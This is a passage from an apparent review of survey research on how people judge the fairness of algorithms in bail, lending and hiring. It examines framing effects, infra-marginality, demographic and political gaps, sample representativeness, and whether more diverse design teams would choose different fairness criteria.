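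In surveys about which facts are fair to use, someone who rejects race as an input may be assuming that an algorithm without it will treat Black defendants better. Harrison and colleagues' respondents seem to have made a similar assumption. They mostly took "race is not one of the features used" to mean that race played no part at all. When an algorithm ignored race but gave unequal results, only about 6% of their comments cited the inequality as a sign that race, or something related to it, had influenced the predictions.

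### Naming the people who gain or lose

Telling respondents who the people in a scenario are can also change their answers. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used a loan scenario much like the one Kasinidou and colleagues later gave to computing students. People rated three ways to divide $50,000 between two applicants, which were giving it all to the one with the better repayment rate, splitting it equally, and splitting it in proportion to their repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200.

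In one experiment, 1,800 people learned that one applicant was Black and the other white, and the better repayment rate was randomly assigned to one of the two. The proportional split was generally the most popular option regardless of the applicants' race. The table shows which of the other two options people rated as fairer.

| Repayment rates | White applicant has the better rate | Black applicant has the better rate |
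|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| 70% and 40% | Equal shares | No significant difference |
| 90% and 10% | No significant difference | Everything to the better applicant |
| 100% and 20% | No significant difference | Everything to the better applicant |

People were more willing to reward the better applicant when that applicant was Black. Another 1,800 people read about a man and a woman, and they were more willing to reward the better applicant when that applicant was the woman. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for affirmative action.

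As with the racial gaps in hiring and bail, a significant result in only one column does not prove that the columns differ. But the three rows that differ all do so in the same direction, and the pattern appeared again with new participants and a different trait, so it is probably not due to chance.

It is less certain whether mentioning race at all changes the answers. A month before the race experiment, Saxena and colleagues asked a separate group of 200 people about applicants whose race was not specified. Only about 50 people saw each pair of repayment rates, compared with about 225 for each combination of rates and race order in the later experiment. A preference could therefore be statistically significant in the later experiment but not in the earlier one, even if people felt the same in both.

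Harrison and colleagues also varied which race was worse off and found no significant effect after correcting for multiple tests, though some of the differences were large. One algorithm ignored race but granted bail to 65% of one race and 41% of the other. Respondents were more likely to call it mostly or completely fair when the higher rate was for Black defendants (81%) than when it was for white defendants (51%). Tested alone, a difference of that size among 77 people would have a p-value of about 0.01, but the researchers made dozens of such comparisons. People in the loan study were also more comfortable with an unequal result when it favoured the Black applicant.

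Only 10 of the 502 respondents gave the disadvantaged group as a reason for their choice. One of them was a white respondent who preferred the algorithm that was more accurate for white people. People may be unaware of such reasons or find them awkward to admit, so written explanations are a poor guide to whether naming a group had an effect.

### When the groups really differ

Recent work has examined how respondents react when they learn that an algorithm's task is harder for one group than for another. Even a rule applied identically to everyone can give different error rates in different groups, because the groups contain different mixtures of high- and low-risk people. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

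Suppose a court flags everyone whose chance of reoffending is at least 50%, and everyone's true chance is either 60% or 10%. In group A, 50 of 100 people have the higher chance, and in group B, 20 of 100 do. The court mistakenly flags 20 of the 65 people in group A who will not reoffend (31%), and 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). These rates differ even though the court treats people with the same risk in the same way, whatever their group. This problem is called infra-marginality because the false positive rate averages over people who are not at the margin, which here is the 50% cut-off. The rate therefore reflects the make-up of the group as well as the rule.

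Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested how such differences affect judgements of fairness. They recruited 85 people through a university's computing department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, between November 2023 and January 2024. Each person answered 28 questions about a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one example, an algorithm trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and one trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Respondents then rated the fairness of three joint systems:

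- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate algorithms were equally accurate, or the question gave no figures for them, respondents preferred equal accuracy for both races. When one was more accurate, they tended to think keeping the difference was fairer. Respondents can therefore judge the same unequal system unfair in one survey and fair in another that adds a sentence of background.

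The preference for keeping the difference is odd because a system that is right 88% of the time for both races is better for Race B than the unequal system and no worse for Race A. People who rated it less fair can't have been trading accuracy for equality. They may have doubted that such a system was possible, or suspected that someone had adjusted the results. If so, the ratings partly measure how believable each option was.

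Tong and colleagues also varied how much training data the system had for each race, but the effect is unclear. According to the abstract, respondents favoured keeping a difference especially when it matched an imbalance in the data, but according to the introduction, they found differences less acceptable when they came from biased or imbalanced data collection.

Most respondents had technical training, which made them more likely than others to know that accuracy depends on the data. Hospital patients might reason differently. The labels "Race A" and "Race B" also removed any history of discrimination from the question, and the loan study suggests that real names could change the answers. One of Srivastava and colleagues' respondents raised the underlying problem by asking afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?", despite having received no background information.

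### How wording can create, widen or hide a gap

Wording affects a demographic gap only if it moves some groups more than others, and few studies have tested this.

The 2016 survey gives the clearest illustration, because Grgić-Hlača and colleagues published separate answers for its 54 men and 46 women.

| Fact and respondents | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it increases racial disparity |
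|---|---|---|---|
| Race: men | 24% | 35% | 15% |
| Race: women | 17% | 50% | 20% |
| Juvenile felonies: men | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies: women | 67% | 80% | 52% |

On juvenile felonies, men were 13 points more favourable than women when the question gave no information. The gap disappeared when the question mentioned accuracy and grew to 17 points when it mentioned disparity. On race, men were slightly more favourable without any information, but women were 15 points more favourable when the question mentioned accuracy.

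None of these gaps is statistically significant by itself, since the margin of error on each is close to 20 points. The change on race is somewhat stronger evidence, with support rising by 11 points among men and 33 among women. Assuming that nobody who had accepted the use of race turned against it when told of the benefit, the difference has a p-value of about 0.01. But the survey allows 36 comparisons of this kind (nine facts, two changes of wording, and a split by gender or race), so this one could easily be a false positive. It is still a reason for caution about the idea that men simply care more about accuracy, which Pierson's answers might suggest. Women responded more than men did to a question that mentioned only the benefit, whereas Pierson's course question also mentioned a disadvantage to women.

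The evidence on politics is more consistent. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) asked 200 workers similar questions about each fact, except that the last question said the fact makes one group more likely to be falsely rated as high-risk. Very conservative respondents rated the facts as fairer than very liberal respondents did, and the mention of disparity lowered the liberals' ratings much more. The paper shows this in a chart and reports no significance test, but the pattern fits the 2025 experiment, in which a larger disadvantage moved Democrats more than Republicans. The political gap will probably be wider when a question mentions harm to a particular group.

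Nyarko and colleagues compared professions instead, and found similar effect sizes among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. This suggests that technical or legal training has little effect on how strongly people respond to information about who is harmed. The three groups may still have started with different levels of support for blind algorithms.

The other studies don't establish whether demographic groups react differently to such changes. Harrison and colleagues randomly varied the disadvantaged race, but had too few non-white respondents to test whether white and non-white people reacted differently. In an appendix, they report that Republicans rated the algorithms as somewhat fairer than Democrats did, and that women and men did not differ significantly. But this analysis averages over both sides of every trade-off, so it shows how favourable people were to the algorithms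 in general, not which criterion they preferred. The statistical model also treats two ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. Three of the 36 estimates were significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

Saxena and colleagues did not report results by respondents' own race or gender. Their gender experiment, which had about 1,020 women and 770 men, could test whether women favour women more directly than anything in Pierson's surveys. The test would compare the gap between women's and men's answers when the better applicant is a woman with the same gap when the better applicant is a man. Pooling the data across the four pairs of repayment rates would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between the two gaps.

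Srivastava and colleagues compared groups in their crime scenario and found almost no differences.

| Respondents | Share matched to equal outcomes |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 78% and 79% |
| White and non-white | 82% and 72% |
| Liberal and conservative | 80% and 74% |
| Without and with a degree | 77% and 79% |
| Under 40 and older | 78% and 81% |

Only about 19 of the 100 respondents were conservative, so the margin of error on the political gap is more than 20 points in either direction. The format may also have hidden real differences. If equal outcomes were the easiest criterion to see in the pictures, liberals and conservatives would both have used it, even if they would disagree after a full explanation. The comparisons also lacked the features that divide the parties elsewhere, since neither choice meant giving up accuracy and no option had a name such as "equal impact".

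No study in this group tested whether a politically charged term can create a gap by itself, and the contrast between the 2024 and 2025 experiments is only a hint that it might. The evidence that naming a disadvantaged group creates a gender gap is also indirect, because it comes from comparing separate surveys. The best direct evidence that added information can divide people by race is Lima and colleagues' experiment on past injustice in hiring.

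Testing directly whether wording changes a demographic gap takes a large sample. Suppose researchers randomly assign two wordings to equal numbers of men and women, and about half of the respondents support the option. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gender gap, they would need about 3,100 people. Detecting a 22-point change, like the one on race in the 2016 survey, would take about 650.

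## What the studies share, where they differ, and how far they generalise

Politics predicts answers to questions about algorithmic fairness more consistently than gender, race, education or field of study. The table compares ten surveys of mainly American respondents. "No gap" means no statistically significant gap, which in a small survey is weak evidence that the groups don't differ. A dash means there is no comparable result.

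| Survey | Respondents | Question | Gender | Race | Education or field | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson, 2017–18 | 163 social media users, 573 from the public, 87 students | Accuracy or less disparity? | Women gave accuracy less weight | – | No gap | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2019 | 100 Mechanical Turk workers | Which algorithm is more discriminatory? | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
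| Harrison and colleagues, 2020 | 502 Mechanical Turk workers | How fair is each bail algorithm? | No gap | – | – | Republicans gave higher ratings |
| Albach, 2021 | 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers | Which facts are fair to use? | No gap | Gap on 4 of 56 facts | Gap on 1 of 56 facts | – |
| Jakesch and colleagues, 2022 | 516 from the public, 607 crowdworkers, 140 practitioners | Fairness or performance first? | No gap | No gap | No gap | Liberals closer to fairness |
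| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022 | 329 Prolific users | Which facts are fair to use? | No gap on average | No gap on average | No gap | Conservatives accepted more facts |
| Bansak and Paulson, 2024 | About 9,000 from an opt-in panel | Which decision-maker, given its error rates? | – | Nonwhite people gave more weight to errors against minorities | Little difference | So did Democrats |
| Mourali and colleagues, 2025 | 1,975 Prolific users | Accuracy or equal impact? | Women chose equal impact more | Black people chose it more than white people | – | Democrats chose it much more |
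| Lima and colleagues, 2025 | 598 (hiring) and 595 (bail) Prolific users | How fair is an algorithm that favours a group? | No gap | Gap in bail | – | Gap in hiring |
| Johnson and Zhang, 2025 | 4,378 parents from a probability panel | Algorithm or existing method? | – | Few consistent gaps | Educated parents favoured the algorithm more | Gap mainly on parents' requests |

Gender gaps appear mostly when the question names the group that will be worse off, such as women or Black defendants. They are absent from the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which named no group, and mostly absent from surveys about which facts an algorithm may use. Racial gaps are similar but are based on fewer respondents.

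Political party doesn't always predict attitudes either. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) reports a poll of a representative sample of Americans about free rides to court in an imaginary place where Black residents live further from the courthouse than white residents. Respondents had to balance how many people turn up in court against how evenly the rides are shared between the two groups. Democrats and Republicans had similar preferences on average, and people within each party disagreed a good deal. Party may matter less to views on how to share out help than to views on whether to adjust a prediction for race or gender.

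### From a sample to a country

Of the ten surveys, only the tutoring survey used a probability sample, and it did not ask parents to trade accuracy for equality between groups. The others relied mostly on volunteers, sometimes with quotas to match the national population.

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) used the German Internet Panel, whose organisers drew people at random from the population rather than relying on volunteers. They recruited people face to face in 2012 and 2014 and by post in 2018, and in the first two rounds they gave a basic computer to anyone who needed one. The paper cites several studies in which panels of this kind produced better data than volunteer samples. Random selection does not remove every problem, since about a third of the panel did not complete the survey.

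An unrepresentative sample often changes an average only slightly. In the bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 51% of respondents were liberal and 25% were conservative, compared with 33% and 29% in national figures. Ratings rose by an average of 0.236 points with each step towards the conservative end of the five-point political scale. Correcting the political mix would therefore raise the average rating by only about 0.05 to 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, depending on how many respondents were "very" liberal or conservative.

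Gaps between groups can go wrong in a different way:

measured gap = true gap + (error among women − error among men)

If a panel overstates support for equal impact by 5 points among both women and men, the errors cancel and the gender gap is still correct. But if it overstates support by 5 points among women and 1 point among men, a true gap of 8 points will look like 12. Matching the sample to the census on gender does not fix this, because the error comes from who joins the panel within each gender.

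There is little evidence on how large such errors are. When Pew compared Google's survey platform with Pew's own telephone surveys, one gender gap was about a third smaller on Google's platform, perhaps partly because Google guessed some people's gender wrongly. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for fairness trade-offs.

Estimates for small groups deserve the most caution. Mourali and colleagues had 250 Black respondents, and the 95% confidence interval for their probability of choosing equal impact ran from 59% to 72%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and Black Americans who use Prolific may also differ from other Black Americans, for example by being younger or more educated.

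### From the United States to other countries

Research on attitudes to AI covers the United States far more than any other country. In the review of 251 studies by Biały and colleagues, 28.3% covered the US and 9.6% covered Germany, the next most common country. Only 10.4% compared several countries, and most of the 251 were not about fairness trade-offs.

The German survey is the best available check on whether the results for gender hold elsewhere, although it asked a different kind of question. In July 2021, 3,930 people read four short descriptions of decisions about bank services, jobs, early release from prison and support for the unemployed. In each, an algorithm decided alone, an algorithm made a recommendation to a human, or a human decided with information from a computer. Respondents rated how fair this way of deciding was on a four-point scale.

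Men and women gave similar ratings, though women rated the job decisions slightly less fair. People over 60 rated the bank decisions less fair than younger people did. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about decisions that could harm their own group, but they warn against reading much into these differences. With about 3,650 people in the analysis of each setting, the study would probably have detected a gender gap of 0.2 standard deviations, so it is stronger evidence of similarity between men and women than most of the "no gap" results in the American surveys.

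The German result agrees with the American survey by Bosri and colleagues, in which men and women did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found automated decisions. But neither result contradicts the gender gap in support for equal impact. The German researchers did not tell respondents how accurate the algorithms were or whether some groups suffered more errors, and they did not analyse race, education or politics.

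The results for politics may not hold outside the United States. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that American party loyalty has become increasingly tied to race, religion and other identities, so political leaning may stand in for several traits at once. In a country where parties divide mainly over taxes or regional independence, someone's party might be a much weaker predictor of their view of equal impact.

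Surveys outside rich Western countries may also need different questions. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that existing research neglects the social conditions of the Global South. They asked Bangladeshi university students about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, course recommendations and AI assistants, which they are more likely to encounter than an American bail algorithm. But if the students' answers differ from the American results, the difference could come from the country or from the scenario.

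### From one year to another

The main trade-off surveys were done before most Americans had used an AI chatbot. Pierson collected her first answers in 2017, Bansak and Paulson collected theirs in 2022, and Mourali and colleagues ran their main experiment in August 2023. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), based on 5,119 adults from its probability panel, gives some idea of what has changed since.

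| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots, 2024 | 39% | 28% |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 50% | 47% |
| Expect AI to affect them positively over 20 years, 2026 | 29% | 17% |
| Expect AI to affect them negatively over 20 years, 2026 | 27% | 33% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly, 2026 | 58% | 68% |

The gap between men and women in chatbot use has almost closed, although the wording of the question changed between the two surveys and men are still more likely to use chatbots every day. Women are still more sceptical, so their scepticism is unlikely to come only from never having tried the technology.

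The political gap has changed more. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but by June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A later Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that concern in the whole population rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

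None of these questions measures a fairness trade-off. Someone can be worried about AI and still want a bail algorithm to be as accurate as possible. But the trend casts doubt on a 2022 finding that Republicans preferred human judges to algorithms much more strongly than Democrats did. That gap may have been partly due to general concern about AI, and if so, it could be smaller now.

The party gap over equal impact is more likely to last, because it is associated with beliefs about equality and merit that have little to do with technology. The evidence for this covers only short periods. The two bail surveys, which appeared in 2020 and 2022, produced almost identical estimates for politics.

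### From answers to settled views

A respondent who has never thought about false positive rates may form an opinion on the spot and change it a week later. Answers that shift after a little guidance would be a sign of this. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025) asked people about an employment agency allocating places in a job coaching programme. Some received a framework for evaluating the decisions by how much they benefit or harm the people affected, and they chose different fairness criteria from those who received no such guidance.

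The hour-long lecture in Pierson's study had a similar effect on one question. Before it, men gave an average rating of 3.6 out of 7 to using algorithms in place of human judges, and women gave 2.8. Afterwards the averages were 4.6 and 3.9. Both rose by about one point, more than the original gap between men and women, and the gap hardly changed. About three quarters of the students (74%) said that at least one of their opinions had changed slightly, and another 18% reported a larger change.

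This suggests that a gap between groups can be more stable than the level of support in either group. A survey might then be a poor guide to how many people would support equal impact after a public debate, but a better guide to which groups would support it most. The evidence for this is weak, because the classes included only 22 women and there was no control group.

Poor understanding is another reason to doubt that answers reflect settled views. A gap between education groups, for example, could result from a confusing explanation in the survey and disappear with a clearer one.

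The gaps by gender and party do not seem to depend on this kind of confusion. In the second study by Mourali and colleagues, 666 people opened the survey, and 594 passed the comprehension check and finished it. Both gaps remained among those 594.

Each person's answers were also somewhat consistent with one another. In that second study, stable differences between respondents accounted for about 64% of the variation in underlying preferences, after allowing for the attributes of the algorithms. In the German survey, they accounted for about half. Gender explained very little of the stable differences in the American study. However, consistency over a few minutes does not show that a view will last, because someone can apply the same quick rule to every question.

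Some of the consistency may also come from how people are asked. In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues describe a tool that lets people set an algorithm's risk thresholds and see how several measures of fairness change. One of their aims is to find out whether the design of such a tool affects what people consider fair.

### From hypothetical choices to real ones

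Survey respondents lose nothing by choosing equal impact, but a bank manager who makes the same choice may lose money, and a voter may worry about crime. Mourali and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their stated preferences, and suggest that recent loan applicants could weigh the options differently from the general public.

In a 2020 referendum, a rare example of a real public decision, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Bansak and Paulson report that opponents spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory, and that their lead argument in the official voter guide was bias against minorities and the poor. In Bansak and Paulson's own experiment, however, the gap in error rates influenced choices less than any other measure.

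The two results are compatible because the voters and the respondents faced different questions. Voters had to choose between an algorithm and cash bail, not between two algorithms with known error rates, and some may have opposed the plan for reasons unrelated to fairness. Voters also heard one side of the argument from the campaign, whereas respondents in the experiment saw the crime rate next to the error rates. The referendum does show that a concern can be central to a political campaign even if people give it little weight in a balanced comparison.

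Other researchers have made the choice more realistic. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* examines online advertising by GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food benefits. The service can aim to enrol as many people as possible or to enrol a proportionate share of Spanish speakers. A national survey found broad support for the second aim, even if that meant enrolling fewer people overall. The trade-off is real, but respondents were still giving an opinion about other people's benefits.

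Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, went further by simulating a market for small online jobs. Some participants recommended an algorithm for choosing workers. Others learned how the process worked, and the researchers told some of them that the algorithm had picked them to label images. This design puts people in the roles of employer and applicant, and could also test whether gender or politics predicts decisions with consequences as accurately as it predicts survey answers.

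The experiment with the Mechanical Turk qualification suggests that, when real decisions are at stake, a demographic gap could be small compared with the difference between accepted and rejected applicants.

### Would more representative teams build different algorithms?

Pierson used her results to argue that the people who design algorithms should be more representative of the population. The argument depends on the assumptions that demographic traits predict views on fairness, that designers differ from the population on those traits, and that designers' views influence what they build.

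The surveys support the first assumption for politics and, on some questions, for gender. The second is true of gender, since most computer scientists are men, but designers may also differ from the public in ways that have the opposite effect. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the AI practitioners, who had volunteered to take part, called themselves liberal twice as often as the public did.

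Suppose a team is 70% Democratic, 20% independent and 10% Republican, and its members think like members of the same party in the 2025 experiment. Expected support for equal impact is then

0.70 × 66% + 0.20 × 54% + 0.10 × 33% = 60%

Matching this team to the country's 2023 party shares would reduce its support for equal impact by 10 points, to about 50%. Anyone who wants teams to mirror the public's views has to accept this drop as well as the effect of hiring more women.

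The effect of gender is easy to work out in the same way. The estimated probability of choosing equal impact was 62% for women and 49% for men. For a team that is 80% male, expected support is

0.80 × 49% + 0.20 × 62% = 51.6%

Expected support is 55.5% for a team that is half male. A large change in the team's make-up therefore raises expected support by about 4 points, from 52% to 56%. Even this estimate may be too high, because those probabilities exaggerate the gap in people's actual choices, which was probably about 8 points. With a gap of that size, the rise would be about 2 points.

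The next table compares this with other changes, using approximate shares of actual choices.

| Change | Effect on support for equal impact |
|---|---|
| The team goes from 80% to 50% male | +2 points |
| Democrats replace Republicans in 30% of the team | +6 points |
| The disadvantage under equal treatment rises from 5% to 20% | +14 points |
| The accuracy lost under equal impact falls from 20 points to 5 | +25 points |

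On average, each point of lost accuracy reduced support by about 1.7 points. Reducing the accuracy loss from equalising errors by 1.5 points would therefore raise support about as much as the change in the team's gender balance did.

A small shift in average opinion can matter more if a team decides by majority vote. If each member of a team of 11 chooses independently and has a 51.6% chance of favouring equal impact, the chance of a majority for it is about 54%. If each member's chance is 55.5%, the chance of a majority is about 65%, so a 4-point difference for individuals becomes a difference of about 11 points for the team. But colleagues discuss decisions and influence each other, and often a manager decides alone, so this is probably close to the most that voting could add.

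The calculation also assumes that women who become developers hold the same views as other women. General attitudes to AI give this some support, since Pew Research Center notes that women are also more negative than men in surveys of AI experts. In Pierson's classes, too, women objected to the use of gender more than men did. But Jakesch and colleagues' survey of practitioners did not find that women in general put fairness further ahead of performance than men did.

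The weakest part of the argument is the link between designers' views and the product. None of the surveys in the table followed a team and recorded which fairness criterion it chose. Employers' targets for profit or accuracy, clients' requirements and the law also limit what developers can build. Mourali and colleagues note that American anti-discrimination law restricts the use of traits such as race and gender to make predictions or set thresholds, and that a separate cut-off for a protected group could lead to a legal challenge. Even a team that unanimously favoured equal impact might therefore be unable to use the most accurate method of achieving it.

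Designers probably have more influence over choices that nobody else notices, such as which errors to measure or which groups to compare in testing. The surveys provide little evidence about these choices because they give respondents each group's error rates at the start. Someone who would choose equal impact when shown a disparity may not think to check for one.

Other reasons for diverse teams do not depend on any predicted difference in opinion. Pierson compares designers with elected representatives. Disadvantaged groups can vote against politicians whose policies harm them, but they often cannot remove the people behind a harmful algorithm. On this view, members of those groups should take part in the decisions even if they would make the same choices as other designers. Applicants also deserve a fair chance at well-paid technical jobs.

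A further reason is that someone who has been through a bail hearing may know how a juvenile record comes about or how a week in jail can affect a person's job. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that bodies overseeing algorithms should include people with direct experience of the decisions, alongside technical and legal experts. Choosing members by gender or race would not reliably include people with this experience. Fewer than 15% of respondents in the bail survey had attended a bail hearing, even though the researchers had sought out people with experience of crime or the courts.
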